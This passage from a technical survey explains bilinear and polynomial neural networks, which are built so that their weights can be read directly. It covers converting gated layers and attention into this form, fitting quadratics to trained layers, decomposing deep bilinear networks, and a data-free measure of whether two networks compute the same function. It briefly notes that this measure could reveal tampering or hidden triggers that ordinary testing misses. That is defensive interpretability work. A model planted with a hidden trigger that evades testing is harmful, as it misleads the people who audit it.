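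5. Include cheap alternatives among the baselines, next to shuffled weights and permuted labels. The average image of all the 3s also looks like a 3, and so might the weights of a linear classifier. Eigenvectors should predict the network's behaviour better than either.
6. Repeat everything on harder images. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, which makes it easy for a fixed pattern of pixels to match them. Natural candidates are SVHN, the house numbers on which Dooms and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy with three layers, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.
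7. Label the eigenvectors blind. One person mixes the top eigenvectors with controls from permuted-label networks and removes all the names. Someone else says which digit each picture belongs to and which stroke it detects. With 100 real eigenvectors, random guessing would get about 10 digits right, and 17 or more only about 2% of the time.

Blind labelling alone tests only whether the pictures are legible. Before anyone runs the network, the labeller should also predict which of two edited images will give the larger response.

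The replicators should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. The low-rank claim would be in doubt if a classifier trained with weight decay needed hundreds of eigenvectors per class to keep its accuracy. The consistency claim would fail if eigenvectors for the same digit in two runs were no more alike than eigenvectors for different digits. If labellers did no better on real eigenvectors than on the controls, or their predictions were no better than chance, the pictures would not help explain the network. And if a ReLU network trained with the same noise gave quadratic patterns that were just as readable and predicted its behaviour just as well, the case for changing a network's architecture to get readable features would be much weaker, though bilinear layers would still have the advantage of exactness.

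## Choosing or converting an architecture, and what it costs

The eigenvector method is exact only for polynomial networks, which few people train. Most current language models combine SwiGLU layers with softmax attention. To use the method on language, a researcher can train a polynomial model from scratch, convert an existing model into one by training it further, or fit polynomials to an existing model's layers and study the polynomials. Training from scratch takes the most computing time, but what the researcher reads from the weights is then true of the model itself. Further training takes much less time but produces a somewhat different model from the one people use. A fitted polynomial only approximates the original model.

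### Bilinear layers instead of MLPs

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared eight kinds of MLP layer in a transformer trained to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ordinary MLP has two, so he gave the gated layers 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. Pearce and colleagues later ran a smaller comparison on TinyStories, using six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. The table gives the final losses, where lower is better. ReGLU is a gated layer with a ReLU on one branch.

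| Layer | Shazeer, equal steps | Pearce and colleagues, equal data | Pearce and colleagues, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | | |
| GeLU | 1.679 | | |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 | 1.336 |

In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer achieved about 70% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU, so most of the benefit of gating seems to come from the multiplication. Losses typically varied by 0.003 to 0.010 when he repeated shorter runs of the same design, so the gap between bilinear and ReGLU is within the noise, while the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU is probably real. The gap to SwiGLU mattered less after he fine-tuned the models on other tasks. The bilinear model scored slightly below SwiGLU on two collections of language-understanding tests, but it had the most exactly correct answers of any design on SQuAD,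 a set of reading-comprehension questions. Shazeer had no explanation for why gated layers work so well.

On TinyStories, a SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. The difference disappeared when Pearce and colleagues gave both models the same training time instead of the same amount of data, because a bilinear layer skips the nonlinear function, which makes each step faster. But they note that more efficient GPU code could change this, so the equal-data result is a better guide to the architecture.

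In large models, a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size until SwiGLU's training loss was 1% lower, which the paper estimates could speed up pretraining by 20–25%. The gap on TinyStories was slightly larger, at 1.2%, but corresponded to only 6% of the training. Squared ReLU isn't a bilinear layer, so the nGPT result may not carry over to bilinear layers. Still, similar losses at 30 million parameters are weak evidence that the losses would stay similar at 30 billion.

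Bilinear layers also do worse when data is scarce. People who build these networks report that bilinear networks stop improving sooner than ReLU networks when trained for many passes over the same data. This could be a problem for anyone training a small, readable model on a specialised dataset.

### Attention without softmax

Replacing the MLPs makes a transformer only partly polynomial, because softmax attention remains. Ordinary attention computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query. Softmax turns these scores into fractions that sum to 1, and attention uses them to take a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens.

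Bilinear attention gives each token two queries and two keys, and drops the softmax. The weight on an earlier token is the product of two scores:

(q₁ᵀk₁)(q₂ᵀk₂).

Suppose two earlier tokens score 2 and 1 on the first comparison, and 1 and −1 on the second. Multiplying each token's two scores gives bilinear attention weights of 2 and −1, which can be negative and needn't add up to one. A softmax over the first pair of scores would give 0.73 and 0.27. Each score is computed by multiplying values from two tokens, so a bilinear weight contains four factors from the input. The copied information contributes a fifth, which is why Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe bilinear attention as a polynomial of degree 5.

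The cost of ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, because every token compares itself with every earlier one. For n tokens and queries of d numbers, it is proportional to n²d. Bilinear attention allows a shortcut, because the product of two dot products is a single dot product between longer lists:

(q₁ᵀk₁)(q₂ᵀk₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)ᵀ(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ lists all d² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. The model can multiply each token's long key by the information it offers and add the results into one running table. A new token then reads this table with its long query instead of visiting every earlier token. The cost is proportional to nd³, which is lower once n exceeds d².

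With d = 128, a common size, the break-even point is 16,384 tokens. At a million tokens, the shortcut would need about 61 times less computation than ordinary attention. At a thousand tokens, it would need about 16 times more, so one would compare the tokens directly, as usual. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) tested a related attention layer that replaces the exponential in softmax with a quadratic approximation. The layer nearly matched softmax in quality, but the paper rejected it as inefficient because of the computation it requires.

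The shortcut also limits which attention patterns are possible. The full table of weights between n tokens is computed from vectors of length d², so its rank can't exceed d² (before the model masks out later tokens), whereas softmax can produce a table of rank n. With d = 128, the limit matters only beyond 16,384 tokens. Bilinear attention starts to need less compute at that same point, so the shortcut saves compute only when the limit applies.

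Other work suggests that softmax can be replaced. *PolySketchFormer* (2023) reports results comparable to softmax when the attention weight is a fourth or higher even power of the score. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) found that attention weights needn't be positive or sum to one for comparable performance. But bilinear attention multiplies only two scores, so it had to be tested separately.

### A fully polynomial language model

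Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each model used a different combination of MLP layers (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear), and Riggs measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Switching to bilinear MLP layers made almost no difference, while switching to bilinear attention slightly increased the training needed. The fully polynomial model, which used both, needed about 4% more batches of data.

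Riggs's own estimate is much less precise, with bilinear attention anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. The extra queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention ran much faster because it used optimised GPU code, so he assumed equal speed per step. He also normalised the queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation. He trained one model per combination, so some of the 4% could be chance.

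In Riggs's earlier runs with models the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the polynomial versions did much worse. He suspects the training code, which other people had carefully tuned for softmax attention at that size, though it could also be that polynomial versions catch up as models grow. If he is right, the 500-million-parameter result may also depend on settings that didn't suit either design well. Tuning each architecture separately at several sizes would settle this.

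In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, he estimates that polynomial transformers are "conservatively 90% as efficient" as ordinary ones. He also reports that bilinear attention spreads its weight over more tokens than softmax does, so he expects findings about bilinear layers to carry over to ordinary models better than findings about bilinear attention. He says he can't yet interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so for now the loss of efficiency gives a model that is easier to analyse but that nobody has fully explained.

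Training deep polynomial networks also requires normalisation. Doubling the input of a bilinear layer quadruples its output, and doubling the input of a plain stack of ten such layers multiplies the output by 2¹⁰²⁴. Designers prevent this by dividing each layer's input by its length. Division isn't polynomial, but in a single layer it only rescales the output, to xᵀQx divided by the squared length of x, and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In a deeper network the scale differs from layer to layer and from input to input, so the weights alone no longer determine how strongly the layers' contributions combine. Riggs argues that one can still treat this kind of normalisation as part of a tensor network.

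### Fading out the gate

SwiGLU already contains a bilinear layer, so Pearce and colleagues tried removing the nonlinear function from a trained model. The function is

Swish(v) = v · sigmoid(βv),

where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. Most models use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function simply halves its input, and the layer is bilinear. Lowering β gradually moves between the two:

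| v | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.14 | −0.55 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.45 | 1.5 |

The original gate nearly shuts off strongly negative inputs, while at β = 0 the function treats positive and negative inputs alike.

They used TinyLlama-1.1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already pretrained on three trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained for another 280 million. A control model received the same extra training with its gate unchanged. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, so its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and they had tried only one schedule. The conversion ran on a single GPU and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the pretraining.

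The extra training is necessary because the other weights have adapted to the gate. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) studied models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Models trained from the start with a gate that closes for large positive inputs did nearly as well as SwiGLU models. But suppressing those inputs in an already trained SwiGLU model raised the loss in every run.

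A fade-out leaves the softmax attention in place. The model could also lose a rare ability, or a hidden behaviour that a researcher wanted to find, without a noticeable change in the average loss. Interpreting the converted weights explains the converted model, and a researcher would still need to check that the original does the same thing in the same way. Pearce and colleagues did not attempt this, and the language models they analysed were all trained from scratch. Keeping an almost bilinear gate, as Abohwo and Mosen did, is a compromise that gives up exactness.

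### Fitting a polynomial to a trained layer

Belrose and Rigg compute the linear or quadratic function that best approximates an MLP or gated layer of a trained network, without changing the network. The best function is the one with the smallest average squared error, which depends on the distribution of inputs. They assume this distribution is Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A Gaussian is determined by the average of each input and by how strongly each pair of inputs varies together (their covariance). Among all distributions with the same averages and covariances, it adds the least further structure, so the fit can't capture finer details of a dataset.

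The assumption also makes the calculation possible. A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, so an average over hundreds of inputs reduces to averages over one or a few numbers, which have known formulas for ReLU and GeLU. For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum y has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is approximately

ReLU(y) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5y + 0.2y².

This accounts for 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line.

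| y | ReLU | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.7 |

The quadratic fits the real neuron well for typical inputs and badly for extreme ones. At an input of −5, the neuron is off, but the quadratic gives a large positive output. This weakens one of the main reasons for reading weights, which is to learn what a network does on inputs unlike those anyone has tested.

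To fit a whole layer, Belrose and Rigg treat every product of two inputs as an additional input and solve an ordinary linear regression. This requires the covariance of every pair of these inputs. MNIST has 307,720 products of pixels, so the table of covariances has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of a high-end GPU. They therefore started by solving exactly the unrealistic case where all pixels are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Almost all the covariances would then be zero, and each coefficient can be calculated separately. They improved the result by gradient descent on artificial samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the averages and covariances of one digit. So for the quadratic fit to MNIST, only the starting point has a closed form, and the final polynomial depends on statistics of the dataset.

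On the artificial samples, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Another test used real images, from which the ten pixel patterns through which the linear fit affects the scores were erased one by one. The ReLU network's accuracy fell in step with that of the linear and quadratic fits. It was below 50% after four patterns and near chance after ten, although people could still read the digits. The network therefore relies on the patterns that the linear fit identified, but the test doesn't show whether it also relies on the eigenvectors of the quadratic.

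If the quadratic fits poorly, a higher-degree polynomial is rarely practical. For an MLP the size of GPT-2 small's, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the calculation needs a table of 1.8 billion numbers for a quadratic and 1.4 trillion for a cubic. Belrose and Rigg say that when the quadratic fits poorly, their method alone can do little to interpret the model.

### How well polynomials fit language models

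Two studies suggest that quadratics often fit language models badly. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, recorded the inputs and outputs of all 36 MLP layers in three small language models. The best linear map explained from 22% to over 99% of a layer's output variance. Adding 16 bilinear neurons to that map usually raised the figure by less than one percentage point, and by at most 13. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear map explained only 4–7%, and the bilinear neurons added almost nothing. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the nonlinear part of GPT-2 small's MLPs, on the tokens where that part was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of it in one layer and 26% in another. He argues that the neurons act as switches, which smooth polynomials can't imitate.

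Neither test tried a full quadratic on the complete input, which is the goal of Belrose and Rigg's method. Whipp supplemented layers of 3,072 neurons with only 16 bilinear ones. Balogh reduced each input from 768 numbers to the 50 directions that vary most, and got similar results with 100. But directions that vary little can matter a great deal. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only the directions that hold 95% of the variance raised a model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

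The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to whether a replacement works. In one of Whipp's models, a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76. Adding the 16 bilinear neurons raised the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points, but cut the perplexity increase to 43. Quadratic terms may therefore matter more to the model's behaviour than their contribution to explained variance suggests.

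Errors also build up when one replaces several layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced whole blocks of Mistral 7B, including attention, with linear maps. Replacing the last block alone raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs that later fits depended on.

Further training can repair some of this. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced five middle MLPs of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, fine-tuning briefly after each replacement, and ended with the original perplexity. Replacing each additional layer then raised perplexity by roughly five percentage points. But the fine-tuning may account for some of the recovery regardless of the replacements. When Whipp fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-2 layer on text similar to the test data, perplexity fell by about 20. A fair test of a conversion therefore needs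 a control with the same extra training, as in the TinyLlama experiment. For a deep model, fading out the gates while all the layers adapt together looks safer than fitting the layers one at a time.

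## Decomposing a network with several layers

A network made entirely of bilinear layers is still hard to read if it has more than one of them. The first layer's outputs are sums of products of two inputs. The second layer multiplies those outputs together, which gives products of four inputs, and the third gives products of eight. In general, L layers produce a polynomial of degree 2^L. The table of interactions behind a single output grows accordingly:

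| Bilinear layers | Degree | Table entries for one output, with 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 614,656 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 8 | 10²³ |
| 4 | 16 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

Many of these entries multiply the same pixels in a different order. Merging them leaves about 4 × 10¹⁸ entries for three layers, still far too many to store. But the network behind the table is small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that its number of stored weights grows only in proportion to the number of layers, because the same few small tables generate every entry of the large one. This makes a deep bilinear network a tensor network. The difficulty is learning about the large table while handling only the small ones.

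### Writing out the terms

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the direct approach in 2022 but never published the work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it from memory in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He rewrote each model as a sum of terms. The first-order terms gave the effect of single words on the prediction, the second-order terms gave the effect of pairs, and so on.

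Logan Riggs, replying to a comment under *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, understood that Redwood had expanded ordinary networks, and said the same approach would fail on polynomial ones because of an "exponential blow up of polynomial terms". In the podcast, however, Greenblatt recalls that the method worked better on polynomial language models and that it "definitely got somewhere". He does confirm that the size of the expressions was a problem. By the fifth order, they had become so large that it was hard to make them practical to compute.

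The terms he did manage to inspect were "a huge mess" of small heuristics, such as attending a little more to capitalised words, and some terms subtracted part of what others had added. Faster computation would not have solved this problem. He found no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics other than training another model.

### A tree of eigenvectors

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues organised the terms differently, by applying the single-layer method again and again from the output back to the input:

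1. Choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 6, and find the eigenvectors of the last layer's interaction matrix.
2. Use each of these eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer before, and find the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix that results.
3. Continue to the first layer, then turn its eigenvectors into images with the embedding weights.

The result is a tree, with the score at the root and pixel patterns at the ends of the branches. For two layers, the score is

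λ₁(μ₁₁(w₁₁ᵀx)² + μ₁₂(w₁₂ᵀx)² + …)² + λ₂(μ₂₁(w₂₁ᵀx)² + μ₂₂(w₂₂ᵀx)² + …)² + …,

where each λ is an eigenvalue of the second layer, and each w and μ are an eigenvector and eigenvalue of the first. This is exact. It also shows where patterns interact. The second layer multiplies two patterns together only if they lie on the same branch. Patterns on different branches simply add to the score.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on a two-layer MNIST classifier. Each digit typically had one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one in the second layer, so two branches accounted for most of the score. For the digit 6, the positive branch combined sharp lines specific to a 6 with vague shapes unlike a 6, and the vague shapes had negative eigenvalues in the first layer. The negative branch was the reverse, with sharp lines unlike a 6 and vague shapes like a 6. They suggest that this helps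 the model reject near-misses. A digit that vaguely resembles a 6 would match the vague shapes on the negative branch and lose score, while a real 6 would match the sharp lines on the positive branch strongly enough to offset that loss.

They offer this as a hypothesis and report no test of it. It is also incomplete because of the squaring. Patterns with positive and negative eigenvalues on a single branch can cancel each other, but because of the squaring, either kind alone moves the score in the same direction as the other would. An image that matched only the vague non-6 shapes on the positive branch would therefore raise the score for 6. The sharp non-6 lines on the negative branch may bring it back down.

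The tree soon becomes unmanageable. This classifier was 300 numbers wide, so each digit has up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, and a third layer would make that 27 million. Pruning delays the problem, but keeping just ten eigenvectors at every branching still leaves a 12-layer network with a trillion patterns. Pearce and colleagues expected the tree to help mainly with toy models, not with very large models or transformers, whose attention layers it doesn't cover. Much of the tree is also redundant, because all 90,000 patterns are directions in the same 300-dimensional space and must overlap heavily.

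Decomposing a network layer by layer can hide a simple function. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁² − x₂² and h₂ = x₁x₂, and the second computes h₁² + 4h₂². The output equals (x₁² + x₂²)², which depends only on the length of the input. But the tree has two branches with two patterns each, (1, 0) and (0, 1) on one and the two diagonals on the other, which makes it look as if the network detects four patterns.

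### Reordering the network from the inside

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues avoid the tree's growth by looking for one set of directions per layer instead of a new set for every branch. Their χ-nets (short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable networks") consist of a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers (each with a constant input), and a linear classification head. The method is possible because the numbers passed between layers are partly arbitrary.

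If a first layer computes h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and a second computes 0.01h₁² + 5h₂², then dividing h₁ by 10 and multiplying its coefficient in the second layer by 100 leaves the output unchanged. More generally, one can multiply a layer's outputs by any invertible matrix, provided that the next layer's weights undo it. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so the inverse has to go into both sets of weights. CompInterp, an informal tutorial from the χ-net project, calls this "gauge freedom". The size of a hidden value is therefore no guide to its importance, but one can choose hidden directions that are easier to study.

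Dooms and colleagues use this freedom in an algorithm they call ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation:

1. **Orthogonalise, from input to output.** Flatten each layer's third-order tensor into a matrix with one row per output. Split this matrix into two factors, one whose rows are perpendicular and of length one, and a small square remainder. The first factor becomes the new layer. Multiply the remainder into both sides of the next layer and repeat. All the remainders end up in the classification head.
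2. **Diagonalise, from output to input.** For each layer, compute a matrix that measures how strongly the rest of the network uses each hidden direction and each pair of directions. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new directions, and its eigenvalues rank them.
3. **Truncate.** Remove the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

After the first step, every hidden direction stands for a table of the same total size, so any difference in importance must come from how the later layers use it. In the example above, orthogonalisation replaces h₁ with x₁² and leaves h₂ as x₂². The output becomes x₁⁴ + 5x₂⁴, so the second direction matters five times as much as the first. An SVD of the first layer alone would have ranked them the other way round, with strengths of 10 and 1, because it leaves out the second layer, which gives h₁ very little weight.

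ODT avoids the explosion with depth because its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Its main limit is width, because the algorithm has to write out each layer's full tensor. For a layer h numbers wide, the time is proportional to h⁴ and the memory to h³. Each tensor holds 17 million numbers at a width of 256, but 69 billion at a width of 4,096, which takes about 275 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number. Dooms and colleagues name memory as the main bottleneck for wide models.

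The error guarantee for truncation still depends on depth. To guarantee that the error in the large table stays below a share ε of its size, each layer may lose at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its squared size, where L is the number of layers. The limit shrinks with depth because the network uses each early layer many times. The divisor is 15 for three layers and about 8.6 billion for 32. This is a worst case, and a real network could tolerate much more. The bound covers only the error in the table, and Dooms and colleagues leave the effect on the model's loss to future work.

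### Reading house numbers

They tested the method on greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. The model had three bilinear layers, each 256 numbers wide, and they trained it with input noise and weight decay. They also trained networks of other depths, and ReLU networks for comparison.

| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
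| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The paper's abstract describes this as "equal accuracy", but the χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points worse at every depth. The table also shows that the task needs little depth, since two extra layers added only 1.6 points to either design. (Some nonlinearity is essential, because a linear model reached only 23%.)

ODT found a far simpler structure in the three-layer model than separate SVDs did. The next table shows the effective number of directions at each point in the network, a count to which weak directions add little.

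| Position | Separate SVDs | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Some ODT counts are so low because the constant input outweighs everything else. Without it, the count is about 14 directions at every position, still a small fraction of 256. Dooms and colleagues think this number reflects the complexity of the dataset.

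They could remove about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Oddly, the loss dipped at around 90%. They are uncertain why, but suggest that the model has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail does more harm than removing all of it.

Keeping fewer directions doesn't necessarily make the model smaller. If every layer kept 77 of its 256 directions, each layer's table would have about 230,000 distinct entries, compared with roughly 130,000 weights in the original layer. The original weights store a large table compactly, and ODT gives up that compact form. Removing 90% of the directions does make the model smaller, leaving about 9,000 entries per layer.

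In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying a hidden number by a constant only scales it, so these layers mostly compute weighted sums. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors for each digit back to the pixels using only the linear terms. Each digit's top eigenvector looks like a typical example of that digit, and the second often shows its most recognisable stroke. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 and makes it resemble a 9. The most important directions of the embedding include edge detectors and rough digit shapes.

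These pictures are approximations, unlike those from a single-layer model, because the tracing ignores the quadratic terms in the first two layers. The 90% figure describes the weights, not the network's behavior on real images. As Berkes and Wiskott found for single quadratic functions, the balance between linear and quadratic terms depends on the size of the inputs. Deleting the quadratic terms from the first two layers and counting how many predictions change would test the approximation, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

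Relying on a few pictures may also be misleading. In one worked example, the model correctly classified a 3 that looked much like a 9. The strongest positive contribution came from a pattern for 9, and 3 scored slightly higher only because many weaker negative patterns lowered the score for 9.

If the first two layers were exactly linear, the whole model would be equivalent to a single bilinear layer. ODT showed how close the model comes to this, which separate SVDs did not. But a network this close to a single layer makes little use of its depth, so testing ODT on it doesn't show that the method can untangle a deep model whose early layers compute complicated products.

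### Important directions without names

ODT ranks the directions in a layer, but someone still has to work out what each one represents. This was possible in the SVHN model because the early layers were nearly linear, so a hidden direction corresponded to an image. In a network whose early layers are not nearly linear, a direction in the second layer is a polynomial of degree four in the pixels, which no single image can display. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret.

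ODT's ranking shows how much of the effect a mechanism accounts for, which Greenblatt says interpretability papers often omit. He warns that researchers find one part of how a model does something and mistake it for the whole explanation. ODT at least shows how much of the network remains after the named directions. But if the model's behaviour is made up of hundreds of small heuristics, as he found with "is" and "was", the ranked list will be long and each item may mix several of them.

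Mixing is likely because the directions must be perpendicular, as with the eigenvectors of a single layer. The tutorial recommends combining the method with techniques that look for sparse features. The ranking also treats all inputs alike, so a direction can rank high because of pixel combinations that never occur in photographs. Partly for this reason, Dooms and colleagues plan to include dataset statistics in the decomposition.

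ODT can also miss a simpler description of the same function. In the example with output (x₁² + x₂²)², it would find two equally important hidden directions, although a network with a single hidden number, x₁² + x₂², computes the same output. The algorithm removes redundancy within each layer's table, but not the kind that appears only after multiplying out the layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that removing this second kind too would require building the full table.

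In the later paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a formal framework for judging explanations. It draws on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest description. They argue that an explanation must be faithful to the original computation, not just reproduce its output. Under this framework, a list of 14 unnamed directions is a good start on a short description, but a reader still can't tell from it what the network detects.

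### Residual connections and normalisation

The SVHN model has no residual connections, whereas a transformer has one around every layer. Suppose the first layer adds f(x) to its input, and the second applies a bilinear function g to the result and adds that. The output is then

x + f(x) + g(x, x) + 2g(x, f(x)) + g(f(x), f(x)).

These terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The expression is still a polynomial, and with a constant input of 1, each layer's table can include the residual connection, because x is the product of x and 1. But all layers now read from and write to the same list of numbers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that this fixes the choice of hidden directions. Changing the directions for one layer alone would turn the residual connection from a plain copy into a matrix, and the layers would lose the shared coordinates that make it easy to multiply the weights of distant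 layers together. The CompInterp tutorial suggests treating the residual path and the layer as separate networks and adding them, but its chapters on residual connections and attention are still empty.

Normalisation is a bigger obstacle. The SVHN model divided its activations by an average length measured over many images. This average was fixed after training, so Dooms and colleagues could fold it into the neighbouring weights and keep the decomposition exact. According to the tutorial, this kind of normalisation fails when inputs vary too much in length, because dividing them all by the same number leaves the ratios between their lengths unchanged. Deeper models therefore usually divide each input by its own length, which changes from input to input and so can't be folded into the weights.

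One way round this is to let the table change with the input too. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which writes an entire transformer, including its normalisation and residual connections, as a single fourth-order tensor. But this tensor is different for every input, so the analysis is no longer data-free. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead removed almost all the normalisation from a small language model with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs. They kept one division, just before the final scores, by a number computed from the first token. Everything before that division is a polynomial. The division scales all the scores by the same positive number, so it changes the model's confidence but not which word it ranks first. It is an open question whether a model with many more layers would train stably with so little normalisation.

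## Comparing two networks without data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the weights alone to measure whether two polynomial networks compute the same function, without needing to know what any part of either network means. Researchers could use this measure, called tensor similarity, to check whether a simplified model still computes what the original did, find when a network changes during training, or detect tampering.

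### What the measure has to do

They require the measure to be independent of any dataset, to stay the same when the weights change but the network's function doesn't, and to take little compute for large networks.

Running both networks on the same inputs and comparing their outputs fails the first requirement. Two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on images that contain a hidden trigger. Adding inputs reduces the sampling error only slowly, since halving it takes four times as many inputs.

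Comparing the raw weights needs no inputs, but it can make two networks look different when they compute the same function. Suppose one network squares x₁ in its first neuron and x₂ in its second, then adds the results. Another does the same with the neurons in the opposite order. Both compute x₁² + x₂², but their weights, listed neuron by neuron, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of zero.

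Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues treat two networks as the same if the outputs of one are always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. This is sensible for a classifier because doubling every score doesn't change its answers. But their measure also counts any part shared by all ten digit scores unless one subtracts it first, even though that part doesn't affect the answers either.

### The formula for one layer

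For one output of a bilinear layer without biases, the two networks compute xᵀAx and xᵀBx, where A and B are their symmetric interaction matrices. We can average the product of these two outputs over random x, with each entry drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1).

Multiplied out, this product is a sum of terms A_ij B_kl x_i x_j x_k x_l. Since the inputs are independent and average zero, a term contributes only if its four inputs form pairs. They can do so in three ways:

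- i = j and k = l, which contributes tr(A)tr(B), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries;
- i = k and j = l, which contributes tr(AB);
- i = l and j = k, which contributes tr(AB) again, because the matrices are symmetric.

If all four inputs are the same, all three pairings apply, which is correct because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian number averages 3. The average product is therefore

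2tr(AB) + tr(A)tr(B).

The similarity is this quantity divided by the geometric mean of the same quantity for A with itself and for B with itself.

For example, let A be the table for x₁² − x₂², with 1 and −1 on the diagonal, and let B be the table for x₁², with 1 and 0.

| Pair | 2tr(AB) term | tr(A)tr(B) term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 |
| A with A | 4 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
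| B with B | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |

The similarity is 2/(√4 × √3), or about 0.58. The plain cosine between the two matrices is higher, at 1/√2 or about 0.71. They differ because the plain cosine ignores the average outputs, which are 1 for x₁² and 0 for x₁² − x₂². For Gaussian inputs, the plain cosine equals the correlation between the two outputs. Either number reaches 1 only if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so both can confirm that two layers compute the same function up to a positive scale factor.

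For a layer with several outputs, one adds up the average products for all of them before dividing. Comparing a single output, such as the score for 9, can also show where two networks differ. Biases need separate treatment because their constant input of 1 isn't Gaussian. Its fourth power is 1, while the fourth power of a standard Gaussian input averages 3, so the formula would give the constant terms too much weight.

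### Extending it to deep networks

A deep network's full table is too large to build, but one can compare two networks layer by layer. The calculation keeps a small matrix G that records how similar each hidden number in the first network is to each hidden number in the second. (Dooms and colleagues used the same kind of recursion in the χ-net work.)

1. Start with G as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each input matches itself and nothing else.
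2. Compare every neuron in the first network's layer with every neuron in the second's. If their weight rows are l, r and l′, r′, the comparison is (lᵀGl′)(rᵀGr′) + (lᵀGr′)(rᵀGl′). Including both ways of matching the branches means that swapping W and V has no effect.
3. Combine these numbers using the two layers' output weights, P and P′. The result is the new G, with one row per output of the first network and one column per output of the second.
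4. Repeat for each layer, then take the trace of the final G. Do the same for each network paired with itself, and divide as before.

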